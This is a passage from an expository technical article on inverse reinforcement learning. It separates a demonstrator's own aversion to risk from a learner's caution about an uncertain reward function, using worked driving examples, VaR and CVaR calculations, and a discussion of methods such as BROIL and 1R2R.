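# A Demonstrator's Attitude to Risk and a Learner's Caution about an Uncertain Reward

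## Two kinds of risk when a machine learns from people

Inverse reinforcement learning is a group of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. For example, a machine records someone driving, infers a reward function (a rule that scores situations and actions) that would explain the behaviour, and then uses that function to plan. The machine may slow down because the person dislikes gambles or because it has too little evidence to tell which reward function the person has, and researchers use the word "risk-averse" for both.

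Suppose a driver is on an icy road she has known for years. If she keeps her speed, she usually gets home early, but about one time in twenty she skids. An early arrival is worth 10 to her, a skid −90 and a slow, safe trip 4. Keeping her speed is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 on average, which is more than 4, but she slows down anyway. She knows the odds and how much she would hate a skid, but she can't know whether she would skid on this trip.

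A car that learned from her driving later comes to a square laid with red paving, a surface she never drove on. The tyres grip it well and the physics is not in doubt, but her recorded trips don't show whether she would treat the paving as road or as a place for people on foot. Suppose the car's software assigns a 95% probability to "road", where crossing scores 10, and 5% to "keep off", where crossing scores −90. Going round scores 4 either way. The arithmetic is the same as on the ice, but she would skid about five times in a hundred fast trips over the ice, whereas a hundred crossings of the paving would be either all fine or all wrong. Asking her once would settle which.

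### From behaviour to a reward function

The usual mathematical frame for both scenes is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (where the car is, how fast it is going, on what surface), a set of actions, and a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It also has a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ assigns to every state an action, or probabilities over actions. One run of a policy produces a return,

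$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

and the expected return $\rho(\pi, R)$ is the average of $G$ over all the chance in the starting state, the transitions and the policy. In this notation the danger of the ice sits in $T$ and the puzzle of the paving sits in $R$.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function $R$ and looks for a policy with a high expected return. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system called the learner infers $R$ from the behaviour of a person, the demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), say the main reason to do this instead of copying the demonstrator's actions is that the learner can use $R$ to compute a new policy when the environment changes. The new policy can also take the learner into a state where it has no action to copy, such as the red paving.

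Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If $R$ is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the zero function is consistent with anything anyone does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate the ambiguity with a four-state MDP in which the expert's preferred action in one state leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any one of those three states would account for the choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward function remains unidentifiable even for someone with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so a longer recording would not help much.

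Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmful when two reward functions fit everything the demonstrator did equally well but imply different actions next.

Bayesian methods respond by keeping many reward functions, each with a probability. The learner starts from a prior $P(R)$ and updates it on the demonstrations $D$:

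$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R).$$

The result is the reward posterior. The term $P(D \mid R)$ needs a model of how a person with reward $R$ behaves, and the common choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people pick better actions with exponentially higher probability:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_R(s,b)}}.$$

Here the Q-value $Q_R(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable person.

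If none of the driver's trips went near red paving, "road" and "keep off" predict her behaviour equally well, and the posterior stays at the prior's 95% and 5%. Suppose instead that she once took a detour around a red square, and that $\beta$ = 0.5. Under "road", the detour was a mistake that lost her 6 points and had a probability of about 0.047, whereas under "keep off" it was almost certain. This one detour raises the probability of "keep off" from 5% to about 53%.

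A learner that maximises expected return uses only the mean of its posterior over reward functions, even if it has computed the whole posterior. For a fixed policy, expected return is linear in the rewards, so averaging the return over many reward functions gives the same number as computing it once for the average reward function. Ramachandran and Amir use this to show that a learner minimises its expected policy loss by planning for the posterior mean. Policy loss is the expected return of the best policy for a reward function minus that of the policy being tested. With the original probabilities of 95% and 5% for the paving, the mean reward for crossing is 5, so the car crosses, just as it would if it were certain that crossing was worth 5.

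An experiment in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is similar. The learner knew nearly all the rewards in a small grid to within a standard deviation of 0.1, but its prior for one tile had mean −1 and standard deviation 10. The single demonstration was consistent with both crossing that tile and going around it. When the learner planned for the posterior mean, it went straight through, with a Q-value of 8.0 against 5.2 for the detour. The detour would be better if the tile were only about three points worse than its posterior mean, and the prior allowed for far larger errors.

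### Outcome risk and reward uncertainty

Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the standard vocabulary. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the inherent variability of a random event, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Two narrower terms are more useful here. Outcome risk is aleatoric uncertainty about how events will turn out when the reward function is known. Reward uncertainty is the learner's epistemic uncertainty about which reward function is right. A learner may also have epistemic uncertainty about the transitions, as when a car lacks information about how slippery the paving is.

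Outcome risk tends to average out over many runs, and Rigter gives this as a reason that maximising expected value can be sensible for a policy that will run often. An error in the reward function pushes every run in the same direction, so it doesn't average out.

The demonstrator's risk attitude concerns outcome risk. It is how much average return she gives up to avoid a bad draw, and a learner may try to infer it, though most methods don't. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, point out that the literature typically assumes people are risk-neutral. The Boltzmann formula above makes the same assumption, because a Q-value is an average. A risk-neutral model fitted to the driver's behaviour on the ice can make slowing down the better choice only by scoring a skid below −110, when her own figure is −90.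 Singh and colleagues instead fitted a risk attitude to each of ten people who, in a driving simulator, had to follow an erratic lead car as closely as they could without hitting it. Their styles ranged from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral.

People also dislike not knowing the odds, which decision theorists call ambiguity aversion. Singh and colleagues describe Ellsberg's two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the known urn, whether red or black wins the prize. A demonstrator's caution may therefore partly reflect her own ignorance of the probabilities of events. But she isn't in doubt about her reward function, as the learner is.

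### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

To be cautious about a distribution, one needs a number that describes its bad end. Two measures from finance do most of the work in this field. Suppose a learner draws ten equally likely reward functions from its posterior and computes the expected return of one policy under each:

−20, 2, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10.

The mean is 4.6. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. At α = 0.8 it is 6, since eight of the ten returns are 6 or better. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the same level is the average of the worst 20% of returns, here (−20 + 2)/2 = −9.

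If the worst return were −200 instead of −20, VaR would still be 6, while CVaR would fall to −99. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, argue that this difference can favour either measure, because ignoring the extreme tail permits large uncontrolled risks but also protects against errors in modelling that tail. Their caveat matters here because a reward posterior could easily have a badly modelled tail.

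Short lists need some care. A common shorthand defines CVaR as the average of everything at or below the VaR, which on this list would give (−20 + 2 + 6)/3 = −4, and that is wrong. Sarykalin and colleagues explain that one may have to count a fraction of a scenario. At α = 0.85 the worst 15% consists of all of the −20 and half of the 2, and the CVaR is about −12.7. A formula that works for any distribution, lists included, is

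$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\sigma - X)\big]\right).$$

With σ = 6 and α = 0.8 it gives 6 − 5 × 3 = −9, as it should.

Finance usually works with losses, where high is bad. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define VaR as the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with the chosen probability, commonly 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. The work on performance bounds follows them: Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take a high quantile of policy losses. By contrast, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, take a low quantile of returns. If the best possible return were 10 under all ten reward functions, the policy losses in the example would run from 0 to 30, with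 a VaR of 4 and a CVaR of 19 at α = 0.8. These are the earlier 6 and −9 subtracted from 10. (When the best return differs from one reward function to the next, no such simple subtraction connects the two.)

The level is a second trap, because some authors use α for the size of the tail and others for what remains outside it.

| Work | Quantity | Bad end | More caution means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Niekum | policy loss | high | α nearer 1 |
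| Brown and colleagues | return, or return relative to the demonstrator | low | α nearer 1 |
| Singh and colleagues | cost | high | α nearer 0 |
| Rigter | cost | high | α nearer 0 |

From here on, higher returns are better, and α nearer 1 always means more caution. VaR and CVaR of returns refer to the low end of the distribution, while VaR of policy loss refers to the high end.

None of these formulas depends on where the numbers came from. The same ten figures could be the returns of ten trips on the ice under one known reward function. The CVaR would still be −9, but it would measure outcome risk rather than reward uncertainty.

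### Matching the demonstrator's caution, or adding the learner's own

Brown, Niekum and Petrik drew the distinction explicitly when they introduced Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL), a method that picks a policy by a weighted mix of the mean and the CVaR of return over the reward posterior. They wrote that some earlier methods assume a risk-averse expert and look for a policy that matches the expert's attitude to risk. Those methods deal with randomness in the transitions, whereas BROIL deals with uncertainty about the reward function and does not try to match the demonstrator's risk sensitivity. Brown and his colleagues saw no obvious way to adapt one kind of method to the other's problem.

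In its basic form, BROIL applies CVaR to $\rho(\pi, R)$, an expected return that already averages over the chance of a skid. If a BROIL learner knows the driver's true reward function with certainty, it keeps its speed on the ice at every α, because keeping speed has an expected return of 5, slowing down has 4, and there is no uncertainty about the reward. On the paving, a BROIL learner that puts all its weight on CVaR at α = 0.95 compares −90 for crossing with 4 for going round, and goes round. A method that perfectly matched the driver's attitude to risk would slow down on the ice, but it would still have no rule for weighing the two readings of the paving.

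The learner's risk aversion is therefore a design choice, not a finding about the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues motivate it by the stakes: a car that detects an unfamiliar object in its lane should treat it as a hazard, while the stakes are much lower for a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. Their wording could be confusing, since they describe the resulting policies as parameterised by "the risk-aversion of the user". The user may even be the woman who drove on the ice, but she uses that parameter to set how much weight the learner gives to reward functions under which the policy does badly, and we can't necessarily infer that weight from her driving.

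They also claim that the optimised policies are potentially safer than the demonstrations. That seems right in a limited sense, for a learner that hedges where the demonstrations give no information. But this safety is relative to whatever posterior the learner has, and the authors say that BROIL does not guarantee safety and that its policies may not match human intuitions about safe behaviour.

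Anyone building such a system has to start by modelling the person, including her attitude to risk, because $P(D \mid R)$ depends on it. The demonstrations then yield a posterior, which the builder can use to bound the policy loss of any candidate policy. If the bound is too high, the learner can ask for more demonstrations, as Brown and Niekum propose for a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed. The builder next optimises a policy for the bad end of the posterior, choosing how much caution to apply and against what baseline. Testing comes last and has to include the model of the person, because a false assumption about her distorts the posterior, and every VaR or CVaR computed from it will look just as precise as if the assumption were true.

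## Deciding which uncertainty the caution should apply to

A car can be cautious about ice, about unfamiliar paving, or about both. A designer who wants to specify which has to score policies in two steps. For each reward function $R$ in the posterior, a rule $H$ turns the spread of possible returns into one number. A rule $L$ then turns the resulting list, with one number per reward function, into a single score. The learner chooses the policy with the highest score:

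$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; L_{R \sim P(R\mid D)}\Big[\, H_{\tau \sim (\pi, T)}\big[\,G_R(\tau)\,\big]\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is one run of the policy $\pi$ under the random transitions $T$, and $G_R(\tau)$ is the return of that run if $R$ is the right reward function. $H$ deals with outcome risk and $L$ with reward uncertainty. Each can be a mean, a CVaR or a blend of the two (BROIL uses a mean for $H$ and a blend for $L$). A designer who wants the car to respect the driver's own dislike of gambles would build that dislike into $H$.

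*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) similarly uses separate risk measures for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It extends earlier Bayesian-risk models, which applied a risk measure to the expected cost. This amounts to using a mean for $H$.

### Three routes

In this constructed example, a car has three routes to the same place, and every CVaR covers the worst 10% (α = 0.9). Route A is a long detour that returns −6 for certain. Route B is icy and returns 0 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, whatever the driver believes about red ground. Route C crosses unfamiliar red ground and involves no chance events. It returns −1 if red is harmless, which has a posterior probability of 0.9, and −31 if it isn't.

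| $H$ (outcomes) | $L$ (reward functions) | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean | mean | −6 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−40) = −4 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−31) = −4 | B or C |
| CVaR | mean | −6 | worst 10% of outcomes: −40 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−31) = −4 | C |
| mean | CVaR | −6 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−40) = −4 | worst 10% of the posterior: −31 | B |
| CVaR | CVaR | −6 | −40 | −31 | A |

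A learner that is cautious only about outcomes ranks the icy route last, while one that is cautious only about the reward ranks the red ground last. Both use a CVaR at the same level, so a reader can't tell from "risk-averse at α = 0.9" which road the car will take.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same distinction with a utility function, a curve that gives bad returns more weight than good ones. Their first objective applies the utility to the return of each run and averages over runs and models. Their second computes the expected return under each model and applies the utility to that. The first is the ordinary expected utility of the combined distribution, so it penalises C as well as B, although they describe it as sensitive only to chance within a model. With an exponential utility of the kind they use, $-e^{-0.1x}$, B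 is as good as a certain −18.5 and C as a certain −11.7, so the learner takes the detour. To be cautious about outcomes only, the learner has to convert the expected utility under each model back into an equivalent certain return before averaging over models, which puts C back at −4. The second objective works as they describe, scoring B at −4 and C at −11.7, so the learner takes the ice.

### When one of the rules makes no difference

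If $H$ and $L$ are both means, the best policy is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward, as Ramachandran and Amir showed, so the uncertainty around that mean has no effect. This holds only if the learner must commit to a policy now. If the car could ask the driver about red ground before leaving, it would take C if she said "harmless" and B otherwise, for an average of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−4) = −1.3. The question is therefore worth up to 2.7 even to a risk-neutral learner.

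The question is worth nothing to a learner that uses a mean for $H$ and a CVaR for $L$. Without asking, it takes B and scores −4. If it asks, its worst 10% is the case where she says "not harmless", and then it takes B and scores −4 again. Putting some weight on the mean in $L$ restores part of the question's value. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also concluded that risk-averse policies explore less, but their evidence is weak because the risk-averse and risk-neutral learners behaved almost identically in their gridworld.

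$L$ has no effect when the posterior contains a single reward function, because there is only one number to summarise. If the driver has said that red ground is off limits, C is worth −31 and the choice between the ice and the detour depends only on $H$. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis similarly note that their learner ends up with the risk-neutral policy once its belief has settled on the true model. But $L$ also stops mattering if the posterior has settled on a wrong reward function, so a learner with a bad model of the driver can lose its caution when it would be useful.

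When the dynamics are deterministic, $H$ has no effect on the choice between deterministic plans, because each plan's return is certain and so its mean and its worst 10% are the same. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a version of this for utility functions. If the transitions are deterministic and the utility always rises with the return, a person's attitude to risk doesn't change which policies are optimal for her.

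The restriction to deterministic plans matters because a learner could otherwise hedge by choosing at random. Suppose the driver objects to one of two lanes, the learner has no idea which, and the return is −10 in the wrong lane and 0 in the right one. Under a CVaR for $L$, either lane scores −10. If the car picks a lane at random, its expected return is −5 under both reward functions, so with a mean for $H$ the random choice scores better than either lane. With a CVaR for $H$ it scores −10 under both, and the advantage disappears. Brown and colleagues let BROIL choose among all randomised policies, so a BROIL learner can hedge like this. The hedge helps only on average over trips, since on any single trip the car still has a 50% chance of being in the wrong lane.

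Some experiments with a related algorithm fit these limiting cases. In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) present 1R2R, an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning, where a learner has a fixed dataset and can't explore. 1R2R fits an ensemble of models to the data and trains a policy to avoid actions whose predicted results vary widely, whether because of chance or because the models disagree. To see what each kind of caution contributed, they also ran it with a single model, which leaves only the caution about chance, and with no risk aversion.

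In a currency-trading task with a random exchange rate, the full algorithm averaged 64.0 over its worst 10% of runs, the single-model version 61.3 and the version without risk aversion 31.4. Nearly all the benefit came from caution about chance. In simulated robots with deterministic physics, training with a single model diverged on some datasets, and Rigter and his colleagues concluded that caution about epistemic uncertainty was crucial. Their formulation assumes the reward function is known, though in practice they learn it from recorded rewards. The experiments support matching caution to the uncertainty that is present, but they don't test caution about what a demonstrator wants.

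### Averaging the reward functions too early

Once a CVaR replaces the mean in $H$, planning for the posterior mean reward goes wrong when the reward functions disagree about which chance outcome is the bad one. A designer may want to keep planning this way because it is so convenient.

Suppose that on a fourth route, D, the car always slides at one bend and is equally likely to end up on the left or the right verge. The driver assigns −20 to one verge and 0 to the other, and the learner's posterior is evenly split over which is which. The mean reward function assigns −10 to both verges, so under it the slide always gives −10 and the CVaR is −10. But whichever reward function is right, half of the trips give −20, so the CVaR over the worst 10% is −20. If the alternative were a guaranteed −15, a learner that averaged the reward functions first would choose D, while a learner that computed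 the CVaR under each reward function and then took the mean would avoid it.

The error always goes in the same direction. Writing $\bar R$ for the posterior mean reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[G_R]\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[G_{\bar R}\big].$$

To see why, imagine an adversary who can change the probabilities of the outcomes, multiplying each by at most 1/(1−α). The CVaR is the lowest mean return the adversary can cause. On the left side, the adversary picks new probabilities separately for each reward function. On the right, the adversary must use the same probabilities for all of them, so they can't lower the mean return any further and usually lower it less. The shortcut can therefore make a policy look safer than it is, but never riskier.

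Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar error when a planner averaged transition functions. In their betting game, a player starts with 10 units of money and has six chances to bet. The probability of winning a bet is unknown, with a prior mean of 10/11. If a planner treats 10/11 as the known probability, it puts the chance of six straight losses at about one in 1.8 million. Under the full prior, which allows for games that the player almost always loses, the chance is about 1.9%. In the worst 3% of test runs, the planner that used the average lost everything, while the two best planners that used the full prior kept about 10 units, apparently by hardly betting.

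Averaging transitions is more likely to introduce errors than averaging rewards. The probability of a whole run is a product of transition probabilities, and the mean of a product is generally not the product of the means. Rewards are added along a run, so averaging them is exact as long as $H$ is a mean.

### Nested and pooled tails

A CVaR for $H$ inside a CVaR for $L$ is a nested measure. The learner can instead pool the two uncertainties by drawing a reward function from the posterior and then a run of the policy, which gives one combined distribution of returns, and taking a single CVaR of that distribution. On the three routes, pooling gives the same scores as nesting (−6, −40 and −31) because no route combines uncertainty about the reward with randomness in the run.

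A route might return −100 only if an improbable reward function is right (10%) and an improbable event also happens (10%), and 0 otherwise. The chance of losing 100 is 1%, so the worst 10% of the pooled distribution is one part −100 and nine parts 0, which averages −10. The nested calculation gives −100, because the worst 10% of outcomes under the improbable reward function is −100, and that function makes up the worst 10% of reward functions. Using a CVaR at one level and a mean at the other gives −10, whichever level has the CVaR.

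A result Rigter and his colleagues proved in the 2021 paper helps explain the gap. An adversary limited by a pooled CVaR over the worst 10% can multiply the probability of any combination of model and run by at most 10, and must divide that factor between making the bad model more probable and making the bad event more probable. The paper's models differ in transitions, but the same argument applies to reward functions. In the example, the adversary can raise the probability of the −100 from 1% to at most 10%. Under nesting, the adversary gets a factor of 10 at each level, which is enough to make the loss certain.

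Nesting isn't always harsher, though. Suppose one reward function, with probability 90%, gives the route −100 if there is an accident, which has a 5% chance, and 0 otherwise. Another, with probability 10%, gives it −60 whatever happens. The CVaRs over outcomes are −50 and −60, so the nested score is −60. The pooled score is −78, because the worst 10% contains 4.5 percentage points of −100 and 5.5 of −60. The adversary behind the pooled CVaR halves the weight of the first reward function and multiplies the accident's probability under it by 20, which nesting would forbid.

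The comparison is simpler with normal distributions. In the analysis of 1R2R, each model predicts values with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and the models' means have standard deviation $\sigma_E$. The pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}$, and the CVaR, the average of the worst 10%, is about 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. If $\sigma_A$ = 4 and $\sigma_E$ = 3, the pooled CVaR is about 8.8 below the mean. The nested CVaR is about 12.3 below, because nesting subtracts a separate penalty for each level.

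Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, recommend nesting caution about outcomes inside caution about which learner is right. They trained four learners on different random parts of the data, computed the CVaR of return according to each, and then took a CVaR across the four. In a simulated five-lane highway with ten other vehicles, this nested version averaged 341 crashes over 20 runs. A version that took the mean across learners instead averaged 646, about the same as the 617 of a fully risk-neutral version, so caution about outcomes alone seems not to have reduced crashes in this test. The nested version also had the highest average return, which they attribute to a reward function that penalises unsafe driving.

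Their other argument for nesting is weaker. On random mixtures of 100 normal distributions, the nested measure came closer to the pooled CVaR than the version with a mean across models. But if the pooled CVaR is the target, one could compute it directly. The ranking also reverses on the route with the 1% chance of losing 100, where the version with a mean matches the pooled value of −10 and the nested value is ten times as large.

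The 2021 paper by Rigter and his colleagues uses the example of an automated taxi to argue for pooling the two kinds of uncertainty. A direct route through the city centre is fastest on average, but an unlucky combination of heavy traffic (unknown at the start of the day) and red lights (chance) occasionally makes it extremely slow. The passenger is late whichever caused the delay. In the paper on 1R2R, they likewise describe their approach as "agnostic to the source of uncertainty". But they also suggest composite measures as future work, since adjusting the two kinds of caution separately might matter when the estimates of one kind of uncertainty are poorly calibrated. A posterior over a demonstrator's reward functions seems likely to be poorly calibrated, because it depends on assumptions about how people behave. The taxi also learns about the traffic by driving in it, whereas a car that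 crosses red ground learns nothing about the driver's wishes unless she reacts.

### Caution over a whole run or at every step

"Nested" has another meaning in this literature. A designer can apply a CVaR to the return of a whole run, as in all the examples so far, or at every step to the value of whatever comes next. Researchers call the first static risk and the second dynamic or nested risk, where the nesting is over time rather than over reward functions.

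CVaR applied to the whole trip can differ a great deal from CVaR applied at every step. Suppose a road has ten icy bends, and at each one the car has an independent 0.1 probability of a skid that reduces the return by 10. The mean return is −10, and the average over the worst 10% of whole trips is about −28.5. Applying a 10% CVaR at every step gives −100, as though the car were certain to skid at all ten bends.

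Step-by-step risk allows ordinary dynamic programming, whereas the best policy for the CVaR of a whole run may depend on what has already happened. 1R2R uses it partly because caution at every step keeps the policy close to the data. However, Rigter and his colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step risk can be overly conservative and that its values are hard to interpret, and they evaluated 1R2R on whole runs. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that the value can depend on the order in which rewards arrive. The ambiguity-averse objective in that paper takes the expected return under each possible transition function and then applies a risk measure across these expected returns, which avoids a CVaR over time. This corresponds to a mean for $H$ and caution in $L$.

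### How many trips, and whose

The three routes illustrate Rigter's point that chance averages out over many runs. Over 1,000 trips on the icy route B, the average return per trip has a standard deviation of about 0.38. The worst 10% of such averages have a mean of about −4.7, which is still better than the detour's −6. Over 1,000 trips on the red ground, the average is still either −1 or −31. A fleet owner who bears the outcome of every trip therefore has little reason to put a CVaR in $H$, but good reason to put one in $L$.

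A passenger who rides once gets either 0 or −40 on the ice, and the good average across the fleet doesn't compensate her for a skid. If the car is supposed to protect each passenger, $H$ has to be cautious about single trips, however many trips the fleet makes.

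## Inferring rewards from a person who may be avoiding risk

To apply these rules, a designer needs a posterior over reward functions for $L$. If the car is to respect the driver's own dislike of gambles, the designer also needs the driver's attitude to risk for $H$. The designer must infer both from the same record of the driver's behaviour, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

Suppose the demonstrator pays a toll of 6 to avoid an icy short cut that is free but carries a 10% chance of a crash. If she is risk-neutral, a crash must cost her more than 60. If she dislikes gambles, a crash might cost her only 40. The standard Bayesian method allows only the risk-neutral explanation, because it scores her options by their expected cost.

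### How the standard method builds a posterior

Ramachandran and Amir's method starts from a prior over reward functions. A learner with no information about the rewards can use a uniform prior over a fixed range for every state. They suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero when most states probably don't matter, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends when a few goal states are worth a lot and the rest very little. A prior can also link the rewards of similar states. In their dungeon game example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

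The likelihood assumes that the person is trying to maximise her total reward rather than exploring, and that she follows a fixed policy that depends only on her current state. Her choices are then independent given $R$, so the probability of the whole record is the product of their Boltzmann probabilities.

The 2007 paper writes the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a normalising constant, but it depends on $R$. A learner that dropped it would favour reward functions that are high everywhere. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* writes the denominator out in full.

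The reliability parameter $\beta$ determines how much a single choice reveals about the rewards. If one of two actions is better by 2, a person with $\beta$ = 0.5 picks it about 73% of the time and a person with $\beta$ = 2 about 98% of the time. A learner can't infer $\beta$ from the choices alone, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travel preferences, notes this trade-off between the scale of the rewards and the amount of noise. An inferred crash cost of 60 therefore means little without the $\beta$ that the learner assumed, or some known cost, such as a toll, to compare it with.

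There is usually no formula for the resulting posterior, so the learner draws samples from it with a Markov chain, a random walk that visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Pick a random reward function on a grid and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
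3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposal, and check whether any action now beats the one the policy takes.
4. If one does, plan again, starting from the old policy.
5. Move to the proposal with a probability equal to its posterior probability divided by that of the current reward function, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. Then return to step 2.

The ratio in step 5 requires optimal Q-values, so in principle the learner solves a decision problem for every proposal. PolicyWalk makes this cheaper. While the policy stays the same, its Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, and when the policy changes, the new one is usually only a few improvement steps away. With a uniform prior, and a range of rewards that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ states, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the chain gets within ε of the posterior in $O(N^2\log(1/\varepsilon))$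 steps. (A learner can avoid the planning by building its posterior from a person's rankings of whole trajectories.)

They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and found substantially smaller errors than with Ng and Russell's algorithm. One simulated demonstrator had almost finished learning the task, and the other maximised its expected reward over a limited number of steps. Both were imperfect, but neither avoided gambles, so the tests don't show how well the method works with a risk-averse demonstrator.

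### Where the assumption of risk neutrality enters

The Boltzmann formula assumes a risk-neutral person because each Q-value is an average over what might happen next:

$$Q_R(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_b Q_R(s',b)\Big].$$

A 10% chance of a crash that costs 40 therefore enters the likelihood as −4, exactly like a toll of 4.

The Boltzmann noise doesn't fix this. It allows for mistakes, but their probability depends only on the gap between two averages, not on the spread of outcomes. So the learner can explain the driver's paying the toll only as a mistake or as a sign that crashes are very bad. With $\beta$ = 0.5 and a crash cost of 40, the model gives her a 27% chance of paying the toll on any one trip and a 0.14% chance of paying it on five trips in a row. The chance of five tolls in a row rises to 9.3% with a crash cost of 70 and almost 100% with a crash cost of 200.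 The likelihood keeps rising with the crash cost, so only the prior limits the estimate. If the prior were uniform from 0 to 1,000, the posterior mean after five tolls would be over 500, and any loss bound or cautious policy computed from that posterior would be wrong too.

The same limitation applies when rewards are random. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges in a footnote that its model can learn only the expected reward from demonstrations. If one café always serves decent meals and another serves excellent or terrible ones that are just as good on average, the model predicts that a person will have no preference between them.

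### A utility function over the whole return

Lazzati and Metelli give the person two separate components, a reward function $R$ for the task and a utility function $U$ for her attitude to risk. She chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[U\Big(\sum_{t} R(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big].$$

$U$ always rises with the return. If $U$ is a straight line, she is risk-neutral, and the model reduces to the usual one. If $U$ flattens as returns grow (a concave function), she is risk-averse, and if it gets steeper, she is risk-seeking.

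Because $U$ applies to the total, her best action can depend on how much reward she has already collected. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of someone choosing between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the sure money if they have earned nothing so far, and to gamble if they already have €1,000. To see this in numbers, suppose that the gamble pays out half the time and that $U$ is the square root. With nothing in hand, the sure €50 has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble 6.12. With €1,000 in hand, the sure money gives 32.40 and the gamble 32.77, so the choice reverses. (Linear and exponential utilities are exceptions, since adding a fixed amount to every return doesn't change which gamble they favour.)

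The standard method assumes that the same state always leads to the same action probabilities, so it would treat this reversal as noise. To check whether people behave this way, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members what they would do in a five-step decision problem about money, for each combination of state, step and amount earned so far. Ten of them gave answers that depended on the amount earned. This is suggestive, but the sample was small and unrepresentative, and asking about each amount may have prompted people to vary their answers.

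A planner can handle the dependence by including the total reward so far in the state. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so they round the rewards to a grid.

Lazzati and Metelli's result on deterministic transitions implies that $U$ doesn't affect which plans are optimal when outcomes are certain. A learner therefore can't infer $U$ from choices whose outcomes are certain, but it can use them to infer $R$ without knowing $U$.

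That separation needs some care if the person makes mistakes. If the learner applies the Boltzmann formula directly to expected utility, a curved $U$ changes the predicted error rates even when outcomes are certain, because it shrinks some gaps between returns and widens others. The learner can avoid this by applying the formula to certainty equivalents instead. An option's certainty equivalent is the sure return that the person would consider equally good, so the certainty equivalent of a sure return is that same return, whatever $U$ is.

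### A coherent risk measure

Singh and colleagues, extending a 2017 conference paper led by Majumdar, instead model the person as minimising a coherent risk measure of her future costs. Coherent risk measures range from the plain average to the worst case and include CVaR. Each equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions, and the learner infers that set. With about a minute of data from each of the ten participants in the driving simulator, this model predicted their behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible.

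Singh and colleagues object that in a utility model, slight risk aversion over moderate costs implies implausibly strong risk aversion over large ones. A coherent risk measure avoids this, but one of its axioms is that adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the measure. Someone who applies it to her future costs would therefore make the same choice with €1,000 in hand as with nothing, but most of the 15 lab members did not. The inferred set of distributions can also represent doubt about the odds, so it doesn't show whether a person dislikes gambles or mistrusts the stated probabilities.

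### Separating the cost of a crash from the dislike of gambles

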